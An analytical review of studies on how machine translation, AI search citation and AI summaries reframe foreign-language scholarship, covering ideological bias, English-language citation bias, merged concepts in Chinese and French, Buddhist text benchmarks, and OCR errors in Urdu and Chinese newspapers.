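After the main training, developers train a model further to follow instructions and to avoid output they consider harmful. They may also add filters to the finished product. Sharkey (2025), in *Translation and Ideology in the Age of AI*, distinguishes the influence of these decisions from that of the training text. His term *mass ideology* covers the common assumptions that a model absorbs from the many people who wrote and translated its training text. These assumptions enter translations without anyone planning it. *Elite ideology* is what a small group of owners and developers, under pressure from governments, investors and the media, decide to let the model produce.

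Sharkey used DeepL in late 2023 to look for mass ideology. He chose a dedicated translation system because it gives the same output for the same input, whereas a chatbot's answers vary. He changed keywords in a text and checked whether the translation of the other words changed too.

Sharkey tested DeepL on "Die Küchenuhr" ("The Kitchen Clock"), a German short story by Wolfgang Borchert. A young man remembers that his mother used to make him dinner at half past two in the morning, and adds, *Ich fand das ganz selbstverständlich*. DeepL translated this as "I took it for granted." When Sharkey changed the mother to a father and left that sentence the same, DeepL translated it as "I thought it was completely natural." Only the translation with the mother suggests that the son failed to appreciate his parent.

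Another test used a German article about American political parties, which Sharkey edited so that the sentences about each party matched in form. Both used the verb *sich einsetzen für* (roughly "stand up for"), with the Democrats standing up for *sozialen Umbruch* and the Republicans for *soziale Stabilität*. DeepL wrote that the Democrats "are in favour of social change" and that the Republicans "advocate social stability". Sharkey thinks the first wording makes the left's position seem natural, while the second draws attention to the right's campaigning. He suggests that human translators lean left and that DeepL learned this from them.

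The test with the story is the more convincing of the two. Both English sentences are acceptable translations of the German, so a proofreader would have no reason to object to either. But they give different impressions of the son, a small example of reframing caused by a word in the previous sentence.

It is less clear that gender was responsible. In another story, Sharkey changed a character's name from Monika to Max, and "father" and "mother" became "dad" and "mum" throughout. When he tried Theodore instead, the formal words came back, so the change was apparently due to Max being an informal name. Almost any change to a text may alter the wording around it. To show a gender bias, Sharkey would have needed to compare his gender swaps with many swaps unrelated to gender. He also does not say how many swaps changed nothing.

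The evidence for political bias is weaker. "Are in favour of" and "advocate" mean nearly the same thing, and some readers would find "advocate" more respectful. The nouns also differ. *Umbruch* is closer to "upheaval" than to "change", so DeepL's choice of noun arguably favoured the Democrats more than its choice of verb did. But DeepL may translate *Umbruch* this way whoever the subject is, and one sentence isn't enough to tell.

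A fair test would need hundreds of sentences, swaps in both directions, and judges who didn't know which version they were reading. Even if it found a bias in DeepL, that bias would not necessarily be Anglophone, because speakers of many languages overlook what mothers do.

Sharkey's evidence for elite ideology comes mainly from refusals. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, produced a competent English translation of a Taiwanese poem that praised democracy, then deleted it within seconds, evidently because some later control removed it. Sharkey also asked chatbots for translations that favored particular ideologies. GPT-4 refused 14 of 33 such requests in 2023, while its successor GPT-4o refused 2 of 41 in 2025. Readers can notice a refusal more easily than softened wording in a translation that looks complete.

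Bayazit and colleagues compared several models before and after the training that follows the main stage. They found little change in how English the models' internal states appeared, even though the examples developers use for this later training are often less multilingual than the main training text.

A developer's policy should affect the historian's account of the dictatorship more than her account of grazing, and its effect should vary from one company to another. It could also change with a new release, as GPT-4's refusals did. If one company's model turns "seized" into "acquired" and the others don't, and repeating the request rules out chance variation, policy is a more likely cause than training text.

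### Search and citation

A chatbot with web access can introduce English framing before it processes any Portuguese text. In a typical design, a search program collects candidate documents, a second program called a *reranker* picks the most relevant few, and the language model uses those to write an answer with citations. English documents may have an advantage at each step.

The best test of the last step is *Linguistic Nepotism* (Ki, Carpuat and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 270 English questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, each paired with several relevant English documents. An OpenAI model wrote short reports with citations, and the researchers kept 792 statements whose citations automated checks had confirmed as correct. They then gave each statement to other models with the citation left blank, to see whether those models would fill in the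 correct document.

Only the language of the correct document changed between trials. Google Translate produced the translated versions, and the other documents stayed in English. The correct document's content and position stayed the same, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the language or the translation quality. The table gives results for three of the six models.

| Language of the correct document | Llama 3.3 (70B) | Gemma 3 (27B) | Aya 23 (8B) |
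|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85.9% | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Spanish | 76.0% | 80.2% | 49.1% |
| French | 77.4% | 79.0% | 48.5% |
| Chinese | 74.1% | 75.4% | 46.3% |
| Arabic | 67.3% | 78.4% | 43.2% |
| Swahili | 67.3% | 74.0% | 22.4% |

All six models did best with English. On average, accuracy was about 8 percentage points lower for Spanish, 9 for French and 24 for Swahili. The study didn't include Portuguese, but the gap there is probably similar to the one for Spanish. The gap between English and the other languages was widest when the correct document was in the middle of the list.

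Ki and colleagues call this a language preference and argue that it can outweigh relevance. In a second experiment, they gave models one relevant and one irrelevant document. Accuracy dropped when only the irrelevant document was in English and rose when only the relevant one was. But a model that reads Swahili badly would produce the same pattern, because it would miss a relevant Swahili document and ignore an irrelevant one. "Preference" may therefore be too strong a word. Under either explanation, readers see fewer citations of foreign work.

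When Ki and colleagues asked their questions in the eight other languages, models often did best if the correct document was in the same language as the question (28 of the 48 combinations of model and language). An English speaker may therefore get more use out of Portuguese sources by asking in Portuguese and having the answer translated, although that translation can introduce errors.

Rerankers appear to have a similar bias. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested a system that searched Wikipedia in 13 languages, including Portuguese, using about 2,700 general-knowledge questions in those languages. For each question, the system retrieved 50 passages and a reranker chose five. With one widely used reranker, most of the chosen passages were in English or the language of the question, though the paper gives their share as more than 70% in one place and around 60%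 in another. When the question is in English, English passages benefit from both biases.

They also looked for better evidence among the passages the reranker had passed over. They had a model answer each question separately from the passages in each language, and kept the best answer. For English questions, one model's score rose from 70.1 to 79.3 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. The gain suggests that rerankers overlook useful passages in other languages, but it exaggerates the resulting loss because the higher score reflects the best of several attempts at each question.

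A more serious objection is that the questions in this benchmark, MKQA, were translated from English. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) points out that for the great majority of them, only English Wikipedia contains the passage that the benchmark counts as correct. A system that favors English will therefore look biased even if it does so only because the correct passages are in English.

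The objection applies to Wang and colleagues, who used these questions, but much less to Ki and colleagues, who gave their models the same content in every language. It would also matter little for the baldios, since most of the detailed research on them is presumably in Portuguese.

Those studies used systems that researchers had assembled themselves. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, using the chatbots' built-in web search. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC reporting in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, each in the language of the report. Nine of the ten websites that the chatbots cited most were mainly in English. For Hindi questions, the most cited site was English Wikipedia, with 3.1%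 of citations.

The chatbots answered 79% of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. In one case, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots answered from English maritime sources that gave 10–12%. Suzgun and colleagues see this as a failure to find the right source, since the models could read Hindi well enough. An English speaker asking about the baldios might likewise get a figure that is accurate for a different category of common land.

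News differs from scholarship, and the BBC restricts access by some AI companies, which affects what their chatbots can cite. But these people asked in the local language, which should favor local sources. Someone asking in English would probably see even fewer of them.

A source's language is also an imperfect guide to its point of view. *Sources of Truth* (2026) tested AI search products with mental health questions in seven languages. For Spanish questions, 11.3% of citations went to the national web domains of Spanish-speaking countries. Including Spanish pages on other domains raised the share of suitable sources to 46.2%, but the products often sent users to Spanish pages run by the US government. Readers who see Spanish citations may assume they are getting a local view when much of the advice comes from the US government.

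### Telling the causes apart

Search is the easiest cause to rule out. The user can paste the whole article into the chat, turn off web access and ask again. If the English framing disappears, it came either from other sources or from the model answering without having read the article.

The remaining causes, particularly training text and internal processing, are harder to separate. One useful comparison is to translate the article into Spanish, which has its own words *vecino* and *morador*. If the Spanish version also merges them, the lack of a handy English pair can't fully explain the loss. The model may be using an English-like intermediate form, or it may have learned both words mainly through English translations. Only experiments on the internal states of an open model could distinguish these explanations.

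| Possible cause | Typical symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The same familiar English word replaces a local term in models from several developers | Turn search off and add a short glossary; a habit of word choice should give way |
| English-like internal processing | A distinction disappears even between two languages that both have words for it | Translate from Portuguese into Spanish with a glossary; if the terms still merge, internal processing becomes a stronger suspect |
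| Later training or content policy | Softened or missing wording, mostly on sensitive subjects | Replace the sensitive names with neutral ones, and compare developers and releases |
| Search | Facts or categories that the article doesn't contain, with mostly English citations | Supply the full article and turn search off |

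## Translating concepts and arguments

Translating both *vizinho* and *morador* as "villager" is a *merger*. It replaces two source terms with one English term and erases a distinction that the author drew. In a *forced split*, the translator must choose between two English terms for one source term, which commits the author to a distinction she didn't draw.

Human translators face both problems too. They can at least ask the author what she meant, whereas a chatbot often picks a word without asking for clarification.

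### Mergers

French has two words for law. *Loi* is law that a legislature enacts, and *droit* is the wider legal order, including the principles by which people judge statutes. Suppose a French historian writes about judges under Vichy, the regime that collaborated with Nazi Germany: *Les juges ont respecté la loi et trahi le droit.* The word-for-word translation is "The judges respected the law and betrayed the law", which a translator would have to reword.

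A fluent translation is "The judges obeyed the letter of the law and betrayed its spirit." It sounds natural because English speakers already contrast letter and spirit, but it implies that Vichy's statutes had a decent purpose, which the judges defeated by reading them too literally. A plainer translation is "The judges obeyed the statutes and betrayed the law." This conveys what the historian meant, that the judges applied the statutes correctly and the statutes themselves were the problem. Someone who read only the first version might cite her as saying that more generous readings of Vichy's laws would have put things right.

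*Loi* and *droit* are so close together in this sentence that the translator has to notice both. If *loi* appeared on page 3 and *droit* on page 9, "law" would read well in both places.

*Savoir* and *connaissance* cause similar trouble, since both usually become "knowledge". For the philosopher Michel Foucault, *connaissance* was roughly what people know about a subject, and *savoir* was what has to be in place before a statement can count as knowledge. The English translator of *The Archaeology of Knowledge* explained the distinction in a footnote. Without that note, readers can mistake a claim about *savoir* for a claim about how much people knew.

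A translation can merge two concepts even when English has separate words for them. In Chinese, 法制 means a legal system and 法治 means the rule of law, or government by means of law. In 2018, China replaced 法制 with 法治 in a phrase in the preamble to its constitution. If an English article uses "rule of law" for both, its readers can't see what changed. Romanizing the terms often preserves a distinction, but it wouldn't here because both are spelled *fǎzhì*.

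### Forced splits

The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) covers both safety and security. An article on Chinese railways in the 1950s might contain the sentence 铁路安全依靠沿线村民, "railway *ānquán* depended on the villagers along the line".

If the translator chooses "railway safety", readers will think of accidents, and of villagers who kept cattle off the track and reported loose rails. "Railway security" will make them think of sabotage, and of villagers who stood guard and informed on strangers. The choice determines whether the sentence reads as history of technology or history of policing. The author may have meant that the villagers did all of these things and that officials saw them as a single duty. "Safety and security" covers both meanings, but it suggests that someone at the time distinguished between them.

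Context often shows which English word to use. In an article about derailments, "safety" is right and loses none of the meaning. But having to choose one English word damages the translation when the argument uses the original word's full range of meanings, or when the translator doesn't know enough to choose.

One example is Li's (2026) Chinese newspaper article *Strengthening Translation Capacity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Chinese Social Sciences Today*. The newsletter Sinocism published an English version alongside the Chinese, after ChatGPT translated the article and a person edited the translation. The article's subject is 翻译能力 (*fānyì nénglì*), and *nénglì* can mean ability, competence or capacity. English-speaking specialists usually call an individual's skill "translation competence", but "capacity" is more natural for a state.

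Li's argument depends on using the same word, *nénglì*, for individuals, institutions and countries. One step in the English version reads "Individual capacity is the foundation of national capacity." If the translator had written "Individual competence is the foundation of national competence", readers might have asked how the skills of many translators add up to the influence of a state. The published wording preserves Li's argument, but it may prevent specialists from realizing that part of the article is about what they call translation competence. The English version is also inconsistent, since *nénglì* appears elsewhere as "ability" and "competencies".

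Li also says that translation can increase a country's 话语权 (*huàyǔquán*), which is translated as "discursive power" in the English version. The last character, 权, occurs in the Chinese words for both "power" and "right", so the term could also be translated as "right to speak". "Power" suggests a state that wants to influence others, while "right to speak" suggests one that wants a fair hearing. "Power" seems better here because Li goes on to discuss soft power and international influence, but it might be wrong in an article whose author complains that foreign journals ignore Chinese scholars.

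Bilingual readers seem to like translations that show where a choice had to be made. In *Translating the Untranslatable*, Bremerman, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write 2,600 Spanish and Japanese sentences with features that English can't fully reproduce, along with seven English translations of each. Paid bilingual readers ranked the translations for a sample of the sentences. Where a word was broader or narrower than its English counterpart, listing the options, as in "he/she went home", worked well. Overall, the readers preferred translations with a short explanation, especially when they imagined reading a textbook. But the sentences were invented, and the readers could see what was missing because they understood the originals. People who read only English need the explanations more, but they might find them tedious.

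### English meanings in foreign words

A model may merge two foreign terms partly because it gives foreign words the range of meaning of their English counterparts. Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026) tested 16 models for this in *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*. They had GPT-4o translate 100 English words, each with many meanings, into nine languages, including Portuguese. Each model then listed five meanings for every translated word, working entirely in the word's language, and another model checked the lists against dictionaries.

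On average, 20% to 41% of the meanings a model gave were missing from the dictionaries, and about 70% of these were meanings of the corresponding English word. For example, *cravate* is French for a necktie, but one model described trees tied together with *cravates*, as though the word had all the meanings of "tie".

These percentages probably exaggerate the problem. Many words don't have five meanings, so the task pushed models to invent some, and every word on the list began as an English one. The test also involved no translation. But it does show that models usually turn to English when they run out of genuine meanings.

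Asking a model to define a term is a poor check on how it will translate the term. In *AI's Fluency in Other Languages Hides a Western Worldview*, the anthropologist Gareth Barkin describes asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about the Indonesian word *malu*. Dictionaries translate it as "shame", but anthropologists describe something closer to an awareness of one's place among other people. The models mentioned this social side when Barkin asked what *malu* meant, but when he used the word in a question about a situation, they treated it as a private feeling to overcome by building confidence. Barkin was asking for answers rather than translations, but a model translating a text also has to handle the word without being asked to define it.

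### Chinese philosophy and its official English

Several studies test whether models can translate the vocabulary of Chinese philosophy, and their results depend heavily on what they count as correct. *A Comparative Study on Large Language Models in Translating Classical Chinese* (Qin and Xing, 2026) compares translations by ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, with the official English in *Key Concepts in Chinese Thought and Culture*. It uses selected typical cases, which can show how a model departs from the official version but not how often.

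The official version comes from a government project. Ji's *Dynamic Equivalence* (2015) reports that China's Ministry of Education, its State Language Commission and ten other departments launched it in December 2013, with more than 70 Chinese and foreign experts taking part. According to an introduction on the website of the state broadcaster China Radio International (2015), the hope is that the concepts will give foreigners a "more objective" understanding of China.

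The experts had good reasons for many of their decisions. They left *ren* (仁) untranslated because, according to Zhang Siying, one of the editors, "benevolence" covers only part of its meaning, which also includes the respect owed within a family and the unity of all things. But Zhang told Ji that "benevolence" is acceptable where *ren* means love for others, and that the book offers one possible translation, not a dictionary for everyone to follow.

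If a model writes "benevolence" in a passage about love for others, it departs from the official term in a way that Zhang would allow. A model that writes *ren* everywhere agrees with the book, but an English reader may learn nothing. Agreement with the official English therefore measures conformity to that standard, and might even measure memorization if the book was in the model's training text.

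The official English translation also involves interpretation. One quotation in the book, on the term *liangzhi* (conscience), used to read "principles of heaven are conscience". The editors thought this made little sense and changed it to "principles of heaven and conscience are the same in essence". The new wording is clearer, but "in essence" qualifies what had been a plain statement of identity. A model that kept the older, stranger wording would score lower, though some philosophers might prefer it.

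In *Diagnosing the Cultural Gap in Machine Translation of Classical Chinese*, Dong, Wu and colleagues used a different standard, the translation of Confucius's *Analects* by the nineteenth-century Scottish missionary James Legge. Its similarity to a ChatGPT translation was 0.906 out of 1 on a measure that weights each word by how often and how distinctively it occurs. The share of the combined vocabulary that appears in both translations was 0.325.

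A translation with a similarity score of 0.906 can still change an argument. The *Analects* says 君子上达，小人下达, roughly that the *junzi*, or exemplary person, reaches upwards and the petty person downwards. The Chinese doesn't specify what they reach. ChatGPT wrote, "Gentlemen reach high positions, while petty people reach low positions." This chooses the wrong meaning and turns a remark about moral growth into one about careers, so Confucius seems to promise that good people will be promoted. Legge avoided the choice by writing that "the progress of the superior man is upwards". A measure that adds up words across a whole book will hardly register a mistake like this.

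The low overlap of 0.325 doesn't prove that ChatGPT did badly either. Two good human translators would also choose different words, and Dong and colleagues didn't measure how much their translations would differ. Some of their criticisms of ChatGPT are doubtful. They call its "Education should have no class distinction" too literal, but Legge's version is "In teaching there should be no distinction of classes."

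Wan compared how ChatGPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE Bot-5 and Google Translate translated passages containing twenty core Confucian concepts, in a study that includes the newest models in any of these comparisons. Software converted each translated sentence into numbers that represent its meaning and measured how similar the systems' translations were. The average similarity was above 0.73 for every concept, and it was lower for abstract ideas than for those with a clear referent. The systems tend to agree, but the score would be high if they all wrote "benevolence" for *ren*, even if that were a bad translation. The disagreements may be more useful to a reader, since they show which concepts leave a translator the most room to choose.

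### Buddhist texts

Wei (2024), in *The Use of Large Language Models for Translating Buddhist Texts*, compared human translations of excerpts from three Buddhist works in classical Chinese with English versions by ChatGPT 4, ERNIE Bot 4 and Gemini Advanced, all since replaced. Wei judged whether each model translated words accurately, recognized their specialized meanings, and dropped or added phrases. The models' performance varied considerably, but three works are too few to rank them. The criteria are sensible for assessing concepts, but they can miss a shift in the argument around a phrase that is translated accurately and completely.

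*MITRA-zh-eval* (Nehrdich, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a later, larger test that uses 2,662 passages from 32 Buddhist works, each with a published human translation. The models tested, in early 2025, included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have also replaced.

One example is the character 法, which can mean the Buddha's teaching (the Dharma), law, or simply things, so an English translator has to choose one. A human translator rendered one phrase containing it as "Things that are bound to perish", Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "When the Dharma is abandoned", and GPT-4 Turbo wrote "When abandoning the law". The human version is about impermanence, but Claude's is about people giving up their religion, which a historian might take as evidence of a crisis of faith.

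The models translated each sentence separately, and Nehrdich and colleagues point out that the models' translations were plausible for sentences without context. A current chatbot is much more likely to translate a sentence correctly if the reader pastes in the whole chapter. Context can't solve every problem, though. Scores were lower for works that Chinese Buddhists had composed than for works traditionally presented as translations from Indian languages. The researchers suspect that the models were trained on fewer English translations of the Chinese compositions. Works from a little-known school of thought in any language may have the same disadvantage.

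Five specialists also scored 182 of the machine translations from 1 to 5. The correlation between any two specialists' scores averaged only 0.4, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. They had no joint training in scoring, which would probably have increased their agreement. But if experts who can read the Chinese agree so little, a small difference between two models' average scores is almost no evidence of which model preserved an argument.

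### One Japanese article in four versions

*An Exploratory Case Study on Translating Performance* (Tsuji, Smith and Oshima, 2026) is one of the smallest studies, but it comes closest to the situation of someone reading foreign research in English. It compares four English versions of part of a Japanese article by Tsuji about scoring rubrics for student essays: Tsuji's own, one by DeepL, one by ChatGPT 3.5 from March 2024, and one by a professional service. Two professors of applied linguistics scored the versions from 0 to 5 without knowing who had made which.

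| English version | Accuracy | Fluency | Terminology | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 4.75 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| DeepL | 4.25 | 4.25 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.00 |
| Professional service | 2.75 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The two professors ranked the four versions in much the same order but seldom gave the same score, and a standard test put their exact agreement close to chance. The ranking is based on one text, two judges and a long-outdated chatbot, so it can't show that DeepL is generally better than ChatGPT, or that either is better than a professional translator.

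The professors' comments are more informative than their scores. One noticed that DeepL, ChatGPT and the professional service all used "evaluation" and "assessment" interchangeably. In an article about rubrics, teachers judge the students' essays and researchers judge the rubric, and readers need to know which judgment is meant. The translations could have used one word for each. Because they didn't, a sentence such as "the assessment was reliable" could mean either that two teachers gave an essay the same mark or that the rubric passed its test.

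Tsuji's own version was the least literal. It reordered sentences, expanded some ideas and introduced new words such as "univocal". One professor took off half a point for accuracy because of the additions, while the other gave it full marks, judging that it captured what the author intended. An author can decide that her argument needs an extra sentence in English, but if ChatGPT had added the same sentence, it would have attributed to her something she hadn't said. A judge who saw only the two texts could not have told who added it, so accuracy scores are a limited measure of reframing.

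### What vocabulary counts can detect

Researchers can compare far more text by having a computer count the words. Yao and Fan (2025), in *An entropy-based study of Simplification in ChatGPT translations*, asked whether English translations from Chinese are simpler than texts originally written in English. They used 50 texts of each kind. The academic texts were abstracts from translation journals. The political texts were the Chinese government's annual work reports, which they compared with American State of the Union addresses.

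Yao and Fan measured entropy, which is how hard it is to predict the next word from word frequencies alone. If *p* is a word's share of a text, the entropy is H = −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over all the different words. Entropy is low when a text repeats a few words and high when it uses its vocabulary evenly. They adjusted the scores for text length and repeated the calculation for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, as a rough measure of how varied the grammar is.

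| Texts | Vocabulary, academic | Vocabulary, political | Grammar, academic | Grammar, political |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in English | 0.856 | 0.867 | 0.752 | 0.825 |
| Human translation | 0.850 | 0.838 | 0.729 | 0.779 |
| Google Translate | 0.832 | 0.838 | 0.721 | 0.758 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.765 |

All the translations had less varied grammar than the texts written in English. Google Translate also had the least varied vocabulary, but the vocabulary of ChatGPT-4, another superseded model, was as varied as that of the English political texts and more varied than that of the academic ones. These figures contradict the article's discussion section, which describes ChatGPT's vocabulary as less varied than that of the human translators.

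Even a clear drop in variety would not mean that an argument had changed. Suppose the article on the baldios uses *vizinho* five times and *morador* five times. The entropy of those ten words, using base-2 logarithms, is 1 bit. If a translator writes "villager" all ten times, the entropy falls to zero, so the measure detects the merger. But if the translator chooses at random, writing "villager" five times and "local" five times, the entropy is still 1 bit even though the distinction is lost. A model that swaps "evaluation" and "assessment" for variety could score better than a careful translator who uses each term consistently.

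Yao and Fan also did not compare the translations with the Chinese originals. Government work reports are supposed to repeat fixed phrases, unlike American presidents' speeches, so some of the difference in the political texts probably existed before translation.

A translation model can use a more varied vocabulary than another and still score lower on quality. In *GenAIese*, Zou, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 translate 11 academic papers on language, culture and literature from English into Chinese. DeepSeek-V3 did better on an automatic quality score, while GPT-4o had the richer vocabulary. Neither result measures how well the models kept the authors' concepts distinct.

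### When the source country supplies the English

An institution in the source country may frame a work before an English reader sees it, though studies like these tend to locate the framing in the English version. *Large language models in translation quality assessment* (Wang, 2025) describes a large program of this kind, the Chinese Academic Translation Project, which is separate from the project on philosophical terms. It began in 2010 with money from the National Social Science Fund of China. The project chooses humanities and social science works it considers representative, pays for their translation and promotes them through well-known foreign publishers. Its 2023–2024 list had 257 works in 17 languages.

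The project brings English readers books that commercial publishers might never have published. Its selection also determines which scholars represent China. This is framing by selection, as Mona Baker describes it, and it would remain even if every book were translated perfectly. Wang calls the project a state-led initiative in cultural diplomacy and part of an effort to "tell China's story well". Li goes further and presents translation as a way to safeguard national interests and build a national narrative.

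Such aims can affect what counts as a good translation. Wang proposes an unofficial scoring system for the project in which the gravest error is mistranslating a politically sensitive term, such as one concerning the Communist Party, religion or Taiwan. One such error would fail the translation, while omitting a sentence or passage would carry half the penalty and would not fail it. Wang reasons that the wrong word could misrepresent China's position, which is a different concern from misrepresenting the author's. If a scholar's wording differed from the government's, a translator might have to choose between them.

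Wang tested the system by having three AI models judge a student's Portuguese translation of a chapter by the historian Liang Qichao. GPT-4's error count for the chapter ranged from 5 to 20 over six attempts. Claude 3.7 found about two omissions per attempt, while human experts found five. Newer models may be more consistent, but the missed omissions matter because dropping a sentence can remove an argument.

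State-approved English translations also circulate online, where developers collect training text, so a chatbot's translation of a Chinese political concept may repeat a ministry's preferred wording. This would reframe the concept in the state's terms rather than Anglophone ones, and checking the chatbot against the official English would not reveal the reframing because the two would agree.

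## Summarizing foreign-language sources

A summary can reframe a work even when every sentence of the summary is true, because the summarizer has to decide which parts of the work are essential. Unlike a translator, who has to do something with every sentence of the source text, a summarizer can skip most of them.

One summary of the baldio article might read: "From the late 1930s, the Forest Service planted pines on upland commons in northern Portugal, and grazing declined." Another might read: "The article argues that the upland commons belonged to the villagers, so the Forest Service took their land when it planted pines there." Both are accurate, but a reader of the first would classify the article as forestry history and have no reason to suspect that it is about ownership.

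A bilingual proofreader would find no wrong words in the first summary. A model trained mostly on texts about English commons may produce such a summary because it selects the points that English-language articles on the subject usually emphasize.

### A Buddhist text in three summaries

In *Loss by Omission* (The Digital Orientalist, 2026), Edward Ross looked for this kind of loss in AI summaries of Book 1 of the *Milindapañha*, a Pali Buddhist work about a debate between the Greek king Milinda and the monk Nagasena. Book 1 tells how the two came to meet. In November 2025, Ross asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Microsoft's M365 Copilot to summarize it. He gave them a link to an 1890 English translation, so his test isolates summarizing from translating.

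ChatGPT left out that Milinda and Nagasena had belonged to the same religious community in a past life. Such karmic links are common in Buddhist texts, and this one explains why the debate takes place. Without it, the story is about a king who enjoys arguing and happens to find a good opponent, and an English reader could easily think that version is complete.

Claude explained *Abhidhamma*, a particular body of technical writing on doctrine, as "Buddhist philosophy", a phrase that could describe most of the *Milindapañha* itself. Copilot wrote mainly about the book's background and literary purpose, dropped most of the story, and cited 13 sources that Ross hadn't asked for, including Wikipedia.

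All three summaries omitted an unnamed female follower who appears in section 30. Ross points out that she is the only woman in the work who takes an active part in the story. Her scene matters to the plot because she and Nagasena both reach a first stage of awakening while he preaches to her.

In January 2026, Ross gave Copilot its own summary and asked it to list everything important that was missing. The reply was correct that the summary "omits almost all narrative substance", but the list again left out the woman.

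Ross collected only one summary from each assistant and had no human summaries to compare them with. A person summarizing in a hurry might also leave out an unnamed character. Research on whether AI summaries neglect women is mixed. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) cites one study that found too many men in summaries and another that found the selection of content mostly neutral. Both studies predate current assistants. The failed self-critique is more worrying than the original omission, because Copilot no longer had to keep its answer short. Readers who can't consult the source text might well rely on a question like Ross's to find out what a summary left out.

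### Urdu newspapers

To summarize a source in another language, a model has to understand the text as well as choose what to include. *Lost in Translation* (Khanum and Bashir, 2026) examined how GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and LLaMA 3 handled 120 Urdu newspaper articles on religion, regional politics and civil-military relations, all published since Pakistan became independent in 1947. Newer models have replaced the three models it tested.

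They found four kinds of distortion, which an example can illustrate. Suppose a Lahore newspaper reports in 1977 that police shot at a protest outside a mosque. It calls the dead *shaheed* (martyrs) and sarcastically congratulates the government on its restraint.

| Distortion | What goes wrong | What a summary of the invented report might say |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Politically or religiously important information disappears | "Police shot at a protest", with no mention of the mosque |
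| Loss of culturally encoded meaning | The facts survive, but not what the Urdu wording conveys | "Several protesters died" |
| Factual error | The summary contradicts the article | "Protesters shot at police" |
| Reversed evaluation | The article's judgment turns into its opposite | "The newspaper praised the government's restraint" |

The second kind resembles what happens when a translation merges several words into one. An Urdu newspaper can say that someone *shaheed hua* (died a martyr), *jaan bahaq hua* (a respectful phrase for dying) or *halaak hua* (perished, a phrase reporters often use for militants or enemies). "Died" is a correct translation of all three, but it removes the newspaper's judgment of the person who died. The fourth kind is the most dangerous for a historian, who might cite the newspaper as supporting the government it was mocking.

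The study's abstract gives no rates for the four kinds, but it reports that distortion was much more common in articles from before 1990. Khanum and Bashir give two reasons. Scans of older newspapers produce more recognition errors, which accumulate, and the models' training data lacks early Urdu journalism.

They trace the problem to the dominance of English in AI development. That is plausible, but old newspapers are hard to scan in any language. Running the same models on issues of *Dawn*, an English-language Pakistani daily, from the same decades would help separate the effect of Urdu from the effect of age.

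These findings concern newspaper articles, which scholars use as sources, and may not apply to scholarship itself. A journal article usually states its thesis, often in an abstract, so a model can find the main point more easily. A newspaper's position may depend on one verb or on its tone. However, Khanum and Bashir note that South Asian scholars increasingly use these tools to sift through large archives. A historian of religion may never open an article if its summary leaves out the mosque.

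### Errors in the digitized text

Some distortions start before a model summarizes anything. A model that summarizes a scanned newspaper inherits any mistakes in character recognition.

Researchers usually measure these mistakes by the *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the original. In *From Press to Pixels*, Arif and Farid (2025) calculated it for 829 blocks of text from Urdu newspapers. Most Urdu newspapers use Nastaliq, a slanting, cursive script in which letters change shape and stack on top of one another.

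The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a word error rate of 13.3%, compared with 24.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 32.7% for GPT-4o, which Khanum and Bashir also studied. Kraken, the best of the traditional recognition programs, had a rate of 55.8%. Tesseract, another widely used program, added so much nonsense that its rate was 240%.

Even a 13.3% error rate is high. If each word had an independent 13.3% chance of being wrong, only about 6% of 20-word sentences would have no errors (0.867^20). In practice errors cluster, so the true share is probably higher. But the models' most frequent mistake was omission, and omitting *nahin* ("not") can reverse a sentence's meaning. Such an omission could make a summary reverse a newspaper's evaluation without any bias in the model.

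These rates also come from favorable conditions, because Arif and Farid first used software to separate the articles and columns and sharpen the images. Sharpening alone reduced GPT-4o's error rate by 58%, which implies nearly 80 errors per 100 words on the blurrier versions. Without separate columns, models tended to read across the page and jumble the sentences. Older newspapers may be even harder to read, because calligraphers wrote out most Urdu newspapers by hand until computer typesetting spread in the 1980s.

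Recognition errors also affect which articles a reader finds. *Optical character recognition quality affects perceived usefulness of historical newspaper clippings* (2022) cites an experiment with Portuguese PDFs in which search results worsened significantly at a word error rate of 5%. The best Urdu result has an error rate more than twice that.

Chinese newspapers from the same era cause similar trouble. *A Methodology for Studying Linguistic and Cultural Change in China, 1900-1950* (2025) describes the digitization of periodicals from 1912–1949 as still at an early stage, and adds that text-recognition software works less well for Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. A team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology chose five clippings from 1945 that a person could read easily and gave them to Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. HKUST Library's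 *The Cognitive Gap in the Archive* (2026) describes the models' failures but does not report an error rate.

Doubao recognized characters well but often read the newspaper's right-to-left columns from left to right, which reversed their order. GPT-5 read the headline of an article on re-educating Japanese prisoners but failed to follow the columns and invented a ten-point list of policies. Gemini 3 followed the columns correctly but changed 公演日寇暴行, "perform plays about the atrocities of the Japanese bandits", to 公演日常意劇, roughly "perform everyday meaningful plays".

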